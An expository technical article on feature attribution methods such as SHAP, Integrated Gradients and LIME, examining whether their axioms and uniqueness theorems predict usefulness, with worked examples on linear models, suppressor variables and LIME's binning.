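# Do the axioms of feature attribution methods predict their usefulness on real tasks?

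## Feature attribution methods and the properties they are designed to satisfy

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. If a model estimates the risk that a borrower will default, its features might include income, debt and age, and a method might attribute most of a high estimate to debt. The features are usually pixels in an image classifier and pieces of text in a language model. The best-known methods are SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME. People use such methods where mistakes can do serious harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, alerts in intensive care and cancer diagnosis as examples.

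Researchers have no correct scores to compare against for a complicated model, so they have often defended their attribution methods by proof. They state axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have, and show that their method satisfies them, sometimes that no other method does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach when they introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, because every experiment they could think of could not separate the effects of altered data, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved attribution method. For example, if a classifier's confidence falls when someone blots out the highest-scoring pixels, those pixels may have mattered, or the classifier may never have seen a blotted image in training.

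An axiom constrains a method's scores for every model in some class, regardless of how people use those scores. A person reading the scores wants to know something more specific, such as whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan, or whether a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. A method can have every property its inventors proved and still lead that person to the wrong answer. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) still lists as an open problem which axioms people endorse and whether satisfying them predicts usefulness.

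### From gradients to SHAP and LIME

The model is a function $f$ that takes $p$ numbers and returns one (a price, a risk, or the score of one class). The prediction to be explained is $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ is the input. An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p)$ with one score per feature. Many methods also compare the prediction with a baseline, which can be a single reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image, or a distribution $\mu$ of reference inputs, such as the training data.

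The simplest score is the gradient,

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ moves slightly and the other features stay put. It needs no baseline, and it can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose output rises with its one input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output there is 1 and the output at a baseline of 0 is 0.

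SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_j}\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but that this does not hold for the variant that averages absolute values.

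Integrated Gradients deals with flat stretches by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. When the baselines come from a distribution $\mu$, the method averages the result over draws from $\mu$.

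SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group might share what it earns together. A game consists of a set $N$ of $p$ players and a function $v(S)$ that gives the worth of every coalition $S$. The Shapley value pays player $j$

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In words: let the players arrive in random order, and pay each one the average amount by which its arrival raises the worth of the group. To apply this to a model, take the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP averages the absent ones out:

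$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ and reached this simpler average by assuming that the features are independent. The two can differ greatly when the features are correlated.

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. It switches features on and off with a vector $z$ of ones and zeros, where a zero might delete a word or grey out a patch of an image, and records the output $f(h_x(z))$ on each altered input $h_x(z)$. It then chooses the linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$ that minimises

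$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for inputs closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make this regression return Shapley values when the penalty is removed; LIME's usual weights do not. C-LIME, which some papers also call LIME, adds continuous noise $\varepsilon$ to the input instead of switching features off, and minimises $\mathbb{E}[(f(x + \varepsilon) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j \varepsilon_j)^2]$. Its scores are therefore slopes near $x$, whereas LIME's scores compare a feature's presence with its absence.

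### The main axioms

Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee call nearly the same property "local accuracy". Shapley values satisfy it because the gains from adding features one at a time, in any order, sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on more practical grounds, for cases where someone uses the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium computed from a person's credit record. Their argument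 is good when someone has to itemise a premium, but it has little bearing on a radiologist looking for watermarks.

The dummy axiom requires the attribution $\phi_j$ to be zero if $f$ does not depend on $x_j$. The symmetry axiom requires $\phi_i = \phi_j$ if swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $f$, and the two features have equal values in the input and are alike in the baseline.

Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output on every input get the same scores, even if they are built differently. Some popular approximations violate it. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee devised for neural networks, works through the network piece by piece. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies this approach to the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros. If the program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the scores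 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The function is the same in both cases, and calculating Shapley values for the whole function gives each input 1/3.

Linearity has two meanings in this literature. Shapley's own version, as Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states it, concerns sums of games: $\phi_j(v + u) = \phi_j(v) + \phi_j(u)$. Translated to models, it means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recommends for ensembles, where several models vote. Bilodeau and colleagues use a condition about single features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

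$$f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j),$$

then the score of feature $j$ must equal the score it would get from $f^{(j)}$ alone.

Together with dummy, Shapley's condition implies this one. Averaging out turns a sum of models into a sum of games, so the scores of the parts add up. Feature $j$ is a dummy in every part except its own, so its total score is just its score from $f^{(j)}$. The one-feature condition does not imply Shapley's, because it places no constraint on a model such as $x_1 x_2$, in which the features interact. Bilodeau and colleagues nevertheless need only the one-feature condition and completeness to prove that a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a flexible model responds to a change.

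Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms, as does SHAP when absent features are averaged out. The gradient satisfies all but completeness. Some researchers ask for a different kind of guarantee called model recovery, which requires a method to return the true model whenever that model is as simple as the explanation.

### A product of two features

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, with baseline $(0, 0)$, where it is 0.

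The partial derivatives are $x_2$ and $x_1$, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$. For Integrated Gradients, the points on the line from the baseline are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ there is $3\alpha$, so the score for $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. The score for $x_2$ is $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. For the Shapley values, the features can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ is added first, the output goes from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(2,0) = 0$ and then to 6, so $x_1$ is credited with 0 and $x_2$ with 6. In the other order, $x_1$ is credited with 6 and $x_2$ with 0. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley value of 3 for each feature.

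C-LIME and SmoothGrad add noise to the features, which changes the output to $(2 + \varepsilon_1)(3 + \varepsilon_2) = 6 + 3\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the last term is uncorrelated with either $\varepsilon$, so C-LIME's slopes are 3 and 2. SmoothGrad gives the same values. LIME switches features on and off, and the output is 6 when both are on and 0 otherwise. If LIME halves a sample's weight for each feature switched off and applies no penalty, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4 for each feature.

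| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values, baseline $(0,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing feature | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(2,0)$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All of these rows are correct. The gradient is the right score for choosing which feature to raise by one unit, since raising $x_1$ takes the output to 9, a gain of 3, and raising $x_2$ takes it to 8, a gain of 2. The complete methods score the features equally, which doesn't help with that choice but is a reasonable way to divide 6 units of output between two features when neither produces anything without the other. The last row uses a baseline that already has $x_1 = 2$, so only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input, and it receives all the credit.

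### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity for all games on a fixed set of players. Sobolev lists three axioms because one of them combines completeness with dummy. The proof uses simple games, each worth 1 if everyone in some group $T$ of players is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ get 0 by dummy, and those inside $T$ split the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes its scores. The product above is six times the simple game for both features, so each feature gets 3.

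Lundberg and Lee extended the result to explanations that are linear in the presence or absence of features. Their axioms are local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall). They concluded that only Shapley values satisfy all three once the treatment of absent features is fixed. But Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies them, and for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ this method gives all the credit to the last feature. The theorem therefore needs symmetry restored as an axiom, which is easy to do and doesn't change SHAP's formula.

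For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on economics research about sharing the cost of a joint project. They considered methods that accumulate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, and proved that the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry. The Shapley value with a single baseline, which averages over all paths that switch one feature at a time, satisfies the same axioms but gives different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method.

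Adding axioms can narrow the choice to one method, but choosing which axioms to add is still subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi start from linearity, dummy, symmetry and the condition that changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the scores. If one also requires that raising a feature never lowers its score when the model's output never falls as that feature rises, only single-baseline Shapley remains. If one instead requires scores to be proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, only Integrated Gradients remains. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. A user probably couldn't choose between these results without first deciding what she needs the scores for.

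The bigger choice is $v$, the rule for what happens when a feature is absent, because Shapley's theorem applies to the game and leaves open how to get a game from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi describe several versions in use, with a single baseline, an average over baselines or conditional expectations, and conclude that the differences between them make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the theorem does settle how to average once $v$ is given, but their examples show how much it leaves open. Suppose nearly all the data sit at $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, with a rare case at $(5, 5)$, and the model is $y^2$, which ignores $x$. At the rare case the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Either feature alone identifies the case, so the conditional expectation rises to 25 once either is known, and each feature scores 11.25. The game satisfies dummy,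 yet $x$ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Adding a term $x$ to the model raises the score of $y$ to 13.25, although the term in $y$ has not changed. This is consistent with Shapley's linearity of games but violates the one-feature condition.

The same thing happened on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave the other seven nonzero scores, while single-baseline values gave them zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) includes a similar case, in which a feature with a coefficient of zero scores as high as one that the model uses. Such scores would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature, but not someone who wants to know how learning that feature's value shifts the expected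 prediction. Averaging out also has a weakness, because it gives the model combinations of values that may never occur in the data, and the model's output for them can be arbitrary. The choice of a single baseline matters too. A person of average height scores zero for height against a baseline of averages, but generally not against a baseline of zeros, even though a height of zero is impossible.

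Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices of this kind: the value function (what absence means), the reference input or distribution, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule by which some methods pass credit back through the layers of a network. Two methods that differ in these choices compute different quantities, so their disagreement on a prediction may not reflect anything about the model. The survey ends with a checklist of ten items to report: the model and the output to explain, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the value function or perturbations, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, checks that the scores depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways of failing. Reporting these would make published attributions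 much easier to interpret and reproduce. But the checklist doesn't include the user's task, even though its first block is headed "Specifying the Question", so a study could complete all ten items without establishing whether anyone can act on the scores.

A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms, the baseline and the definition of an absent feature must also accept the resulting scores. Its premises do not include the decision the user wants to make, so it does not establish that the scores are suitable for that decision.

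### Three levels of evaluation

Finding out whether attribution scores help requires a test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) classify tests by how close they come to actual use. In the most demanding kind, called application-grounded, real users do their real task, or part of it, using the explanations. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and the experimenters measure whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by people, since a machine's explanation may be better than none but worse than a colleague's.

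Human-grounded tests use human participants but simplify the task, so that lay volunteers can replace scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The last two tasks have right answers, while the first measures how convincing an explanation looks.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of quality instead of human participants, which makes it inexpensive and easy to repeat. Examples include proofs that a method satisfies an axiom and faithfulness scores, which are automatic measures that usually remove features and track how the output changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the definition, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments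 would be unethical. The axioms of feature attribution came mostly from game theory and the economics of cost sharing, without that validation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as their first open problem which stand-ins suit which applications. They proposed a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would hold the measured performance of people who did that task with that method. Patterns in the table might show which tasks have similar needs and which methods would be promising for a new task. They warned that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell takes an experiment in a real application.

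## Recovering the coefficients of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

A linear model is a useful first test of an attribution method because anyone can understand the model by reading its weights, and a method that gives wrong scores here is hard to trust on a neural network. But researchers disagree about which scores are right. Completeness and linearity require one set of scores, model recovery requires another, and the two sets can rank different features as most important.

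### Two answers for one loan applicant

Suppose a lender scores applicants by their savings $x_1$ and their debt $x_2$, both in thousands of dollars:

$$f(x) = 20 + 4x_1 - x_2.$$

The average applicant has savings of 15 and debt of 20, and scores 60. One applicant has savings of 18 and debt of 40, and scores 52.

By the one-feature form of linearity, savings must get the score it would get from $4x_1$ alone. A model with one feature has only one score to give, and completeness fixes it at the output minus the average output, $4 \cdot 18 - 4 \cdot 15 = 12$. The same steps give debt a score of $-20$. For any linear model, they give

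$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

which is the feature's contribution. The two contributions sum to $-8$, the gap between this applicant and the average. The gradient instead returns the weights, 4 and $-1$.

Both answers are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The contributions show why she scores below average, since her debt lowers her score by 20 points and her savings raise it by only 12. The weights show how her score would change with another thousand dollars. It would rise by 4 points if she saved the money and by 1 point if she paid off debt.

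Weights also depend on the choice of units. If the lender recorded debt in dollars, the weight of debt would shrink to $-0.001$ while its contribution stayed at $-20$, so ranking features by weight makes sense only when their units are comparable. Contributions depend on the baseline, and this applicant's debt contributes $+5$ when compared with a group whose average debt is 45.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive the same formula for any method with a single baseline that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity. For a smooth nonlinear model, the formula is similar, but the gradient at some point replaces the weights and the method's scores for the remaining curvature are added. A linear model has no curvature, so all such methods agree on it, even Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

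*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two answers with an experiment on the language model GPT-2 Small. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. On this classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave identical scores, as the formula implies. The researchers then increased 116 of the features one at a time and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

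Contributions averaged over many reviews correlated with the size of the shift (0.256) but not with its direction ($-0.054$). The raw weights correlated with the direction (0.410), while their correlation with size (0.096) was not statistically significant. The averaged contributions probably failed to track direction partly because a feature's distances from its average are positive in some reviews and negative in others, so they nearly cancel. The correlations are modest, perhaps because the weights belong to the classifier while the shifts occurred in the language model. Still, someone who wanted to push the model towards positive words would have done better with the weights.

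Researchers often choose one answer for a benchmark without discussing the other. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) defines the correct answer for data generated by a linear rule as the size of each weight times the feature's distance from its mean, so a method that returned the exact weights would lose marks. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats the exact weights as the perfect answer.

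### Explanations as local approximations

Han and colleagues regard an attribution as a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ near the input $x_0$. To define a method, one chooses a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of perturbations $\xi$, and a loss $\ell$ that is zero only if $f$ and $g$ agree on every perturbed input. The explanation is then

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

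They call this local function approximation and show that eight popular methods fit the scheme with linear $g$. Besides the methods already introduced, these include gradient times input, KernelSHAP and occlusion. KernelSHAP computes SHAP by regression, and occlusion removes one feature at a time. The last column of the table measures the applicant's savings and debt relative to the average, so switching a feature off means replacing it with its average.

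| Method | Perturbation | What $g$ has to match | Score on a linear model | Savings, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Slopes | $w_j$ | 4, −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Slopes | $w_j$ | 4, −1 |
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Outputs | $w_j$ | 4, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrink the whole input towards zero | Slopes | $w_j x_j$ | 12, −20 |
| Gradient times input | Shrink the whole input very slightly | Slopes | $w_j x_j$ | 12, −20 |
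| LIME | Switch features off, favouring small changes | Outputs | $w_j x_j$ | 12, −20 |
| KernelSHAP | Switch features off, with Shapley's weighting | Outputs | $w_j x_j$ | 12, −20 |
| Occlusion | Switch features off one at a time | Outputs | $w_j x_j$ | 12, −20 |

Han and colleagues propose model recovery as a guiding principle for choosing among the methods. If $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then some setting of the noise must make the method return $g^* = f$. On continuous features, the methods that add noise satisfy this principle, but the methods that shrink inputs or switch features off do not, because they return each weight multiplied by the input.

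Integrated Gradients would recover the coefficients if the loss were changed slightly to give the simple model the shrunken input instead of the shrinking factor $\xi$. The method would then return the average gradient along the path, without multiplying it by $x_j$. The applicant's scores would become 4 and $-1$, which no longer sum to $-8$. A method that satisfies linearity cannot satisfy both completeness and model recovery on linear models, unless every feature is exactly one unit from its baseline.

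This matters less than it seems when the model is linear, because dividing each feature's contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its weight, unless that distance is zero. If features are either 0 or 1 and the baseline is all zeros, the contribution of a feature with value 1 equals its weight. Han and colleagues therefore recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary data, and the noise-adding methods for continuous data.

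They give another reason not to switch continuous features on and off. The function $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at $x = 1$, and switching the feature off also gives $\sin 0 = 0$, so the method measures no effect even though the slope at $x = 1$ is $-\pi$. This would happen even if the explanation could be a sine curve. For features with several discrete values, such as a count, they find none of the eight methods suitable.

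Their case for model recovery assumes that an explanation should predict how the output responds to perturbations. That assumption suits an applicant deciding where to put her next thousand dollars better than a lender who has to list how much each feature contributed to her existing score.

### When the test chooses the winner

A linear model can be recovered because it behaves the same way everywhere. For models outside $\mathcal{G}$, Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Define

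$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x),$$

the worst error, over all inputs, of the simple model whose worst error is smallest. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. The explanation belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, so it must have an error at least that large somewhere, and one can draw a neighbourhood that includes the bad point. For example, every straight line misses $x^2$ by at least 1/2 somewhere between $-1$ and 1. The flat line at zero is almost perfect near the middle and misses by 1 at both ends.

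The theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but an explanation could still be good wherever a particular user needs it, because the neighbourhood where it does badly may contain only inputs that nobody will ask about.

Han and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records of countries' health and economic conditions, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would fall 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and ran seven attribution methods on 100 test points.

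In the first experiment, standard software for each method gave nearly the same scores as the matching version of local function approximation. The methods fell into two clusters, with the gradient and SmoothGrad in one and the remaining five in the other. The second experiment applied the methods to the linear regression. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned its weights, and the others returned its weights times the input, as the theory predicts. The HELOC results were similar.

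The third experiment compared the methods on accuracy. For each explanation, the researchers altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the output changed. If the explanation is good, the output should change little. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. The same reversal appeared when they altered the highest-scoring features, and it held across both datasets and the different models.

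The reversal that Han and colleagues present as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem also occurs with a linear model. Setting the loan applicant's debt to the average moves her score by 20 points, and doing the same to her savings moves it by 12, so contributions correctly identify savings as the less important feature. Adding noise of equal size to each feature moves the score four times as much through savings as through debt, so in this test the weights correctly identify debt as less important. The correct method changes with the test even though $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero, so the reversal comes at least partly from the tests measuring different things.

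This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pick a method by its faithfulness score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that if two measures of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently, the choice of measure partly decides which explanation ranks best. Some measures clearly favour particular methods. Sarpong and Commey list one that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output, and note that complete methods pass it trivially.

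### How LIME's settings can hide a feature

The version of LIME in the table replaces a switched-off feature with zero. For numerical data, the public software instead divides each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the training data, four by default. It creates artificial examples by picking a random bin for each feature and a value within that bin. It then records whether each artificial value falls in the same bin as the real one, and uses these yes-or-no values as the inputs to a weighted linear regression.

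*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes how this affects a linear model, using a slightly simplified version of LIME. With enough samples, each coefficient settles near the model's weight $w_j$ times a factor that depends on the bin and on the bandwidth, the setting that controls how quickly distant samples lose influence. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient near zero, as it should, but the factor varies between features. For $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight unused features alongside, LIME gave about 11.4 to $x_1$ and $-4.1$ to $x_2$. Changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of $x_2$ vanish, although its weight was as large in magnitude as that of $x_1$.

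The bandwidth problem turned out to come from the simplifications. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), they analysed the default software and found that for a linear model the coefficient approaches

$$\beta_j = w_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\bigl(m_{j,b^*} - m_{j,b}\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $m_{j,b}$ is the average artificial value in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the bin that contains the input. The bandwidth has dropped out, but the number of bins remains. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between $-10$ and 10, and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are $-7.5$, $-2.5$, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third, so its coefficient is $w_j(10 + 5 - 5)/3$, or about $3.3\,w_j$. With five bins, the averages are $-8$, $-4$, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle one, the differences cancel, and the coefficient is zero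 however large $w_j$ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind of test with ten features, and moving from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

If the coefficient is meant as a contribution, the five-bin answer of zero is reasonable, since a value of 1 is close to the average. The four-bin answer is then harder to justify, because it gives the same $3.3\,w_j$ to every value from just above 0 up to 5. If the coefficient is meant as a weight, the five-bin answer is clearly wrong. Either way, a user who doesn't know about the bins could draw opposite conclusions from two runs on the same model and input.

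LIME for images switches off a patch by painting it in its average colour or in a fixed colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that for a linear model the score of a patch is essentially the sum of coefficient times pixel value over its pixels. Adding up Integrated Gradients scores over the patch gives the same result. With the default average colour, a patch of one uniform colour doesn't change when LIME switches it off, so it scores zero even if the model depends heavily on it.

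### Large weights on features that predict nothing

Weights and contributions both describe what the model computes. The lender may instead want to know whether debt is related to repayment. Debt can be unrelated to repayment even when it has a weight of $-1$ and a contribution of $-20$ in the model.

Suppose applicants keep a quarter of whatever they borrow in their savings accounts, so that $x_1 = u + x_2/4$, where $u$ is the money they saved themselves. Suppose also that repayment depends only on $u$, and that $u$ is unrelated to debt. Then

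$$f(x) = 20 + 4\left(u + \frac{x_2}{4}\right) - x_2 = 20 + 4u.$$

The model uses debt only to subtract borrowed money from the savings balance. People with large debts repay as often as people with small ones. The applicant saved 8 of her 18 thousand dollars herself. The average is 10, and this shortfall of 2 accounts for all 8 points by which her score is below average. Her contributions of 12 for savings and $-20$ for debt satisfy every axiom, but they suggest that her high savings helped her and her high debt hurt her. If she borrowed another 4 thousand dollars and kept 1 thousand of it in savings, the model would add 4 points for savings and subtract 4 for debt, so her score would not change.

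Statisticians call debt a suppressor variable in this situation. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model would still use age to adjust the reading.

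The suppressor's weight need not be small. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended an example that Haufe and others had published in 2014. An informative feature is the sum of a signal and noise with standard deviation $s_1$. A second feature is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio

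$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If $c$ is 0.8 and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the uninformative feature has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one. If we kept only the top-ranked feature, we would keep the uninformative one.

Wilming and colleagues worked out that, for this classifier, the gradient, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does the version of SHAP that uses conditional expectations, even though it accounts for correlations. In the loan example, an applicant's debt doesn't help you predict her score on its own but helps a great deal once you know her savings, and Shapley's formula averages the two cases.

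The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all used the statistics of the training data. One of them, the pattern method, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the loan example, the output depends only on $u$, so debt gets a score of zero and savings gets a positive one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found in a larger simulated benchmark that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

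Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property, which requires any feature marked as important to be statistically associated with the outcome. They regard the usual axioms as sensible checks that don't cover correctness. The loan example supports them on one point. In a second population with the same average savings and debt, the two could be independent and both affect repayment. The same formula could be the best model there too, and debt would be a genuine predictor. A method that uses only the model, the input and the averages must give the applicant the same scores in both populations, so the lender cannot use the scores to determine which population she belongs to.

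They go further and argue that the property is necessary for purposes including model checking, scientific discovery and choosing interventions. This seems too strong. The model does use debt, and deleting it would make the predictions worse, so a developer looking for features to remove needs debt to score above zero. Haufe and colleagues themselves note that such a developer has a different question. The property also depends on each feature's individual association with the outcome, so it can exclude features that are informative only together. If an outcome occurs exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ, neither flip alone is associated with it, and a method with the property would have to score both as unimportant. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which explains suppressors in causal terms, also stresses that features can jointly carry information that none of them carries alone.

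So there are three defensible answers about the applicant's debt: its weight is $-1$, its contribution is $-20$, and it has no relation to repayment. An auditor who concludes from a nonzero score that the lender treats debtors as bad risks is mistaken, because the score shows only that the model uses debt in its calculation, not that it treats debt as evidence about repayment. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same distinction for images, where a classifier may use a watermark to cancel a disturbance without treating the watermark as a sign of the class.

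### What passing the linear test shows

A method can pass the linear test and still be useless on a nonlinear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau supply an example, although they introduce it for another purpose. They consider completeness and dummy too restrictive, and propose to build attributions up from very simple models. Their building blocks are indicator functions, which output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. One first decides what scores such a function should get. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range, so linearity, together with a condition that similar models get similar scores, then fixes the scores for all continuous models. The result is always an integral,

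$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ says how much each region of the input space counts towards feature $j$.

Their first choice for the boxes gives each feature the model's average output with that feature held at its actual value. A feature that the model ignores then gets the average output instead of zero, which shows how much the proposal gives up with the dummy axiom. Another choice of measure does recover the weights of a linear model without a constant term, when features run from 0 to 1:

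$$\phi_j(f) = 2\int_0^1 f(0, \dots, y_j, \dots, 0)\, dy_j = w_j.$$

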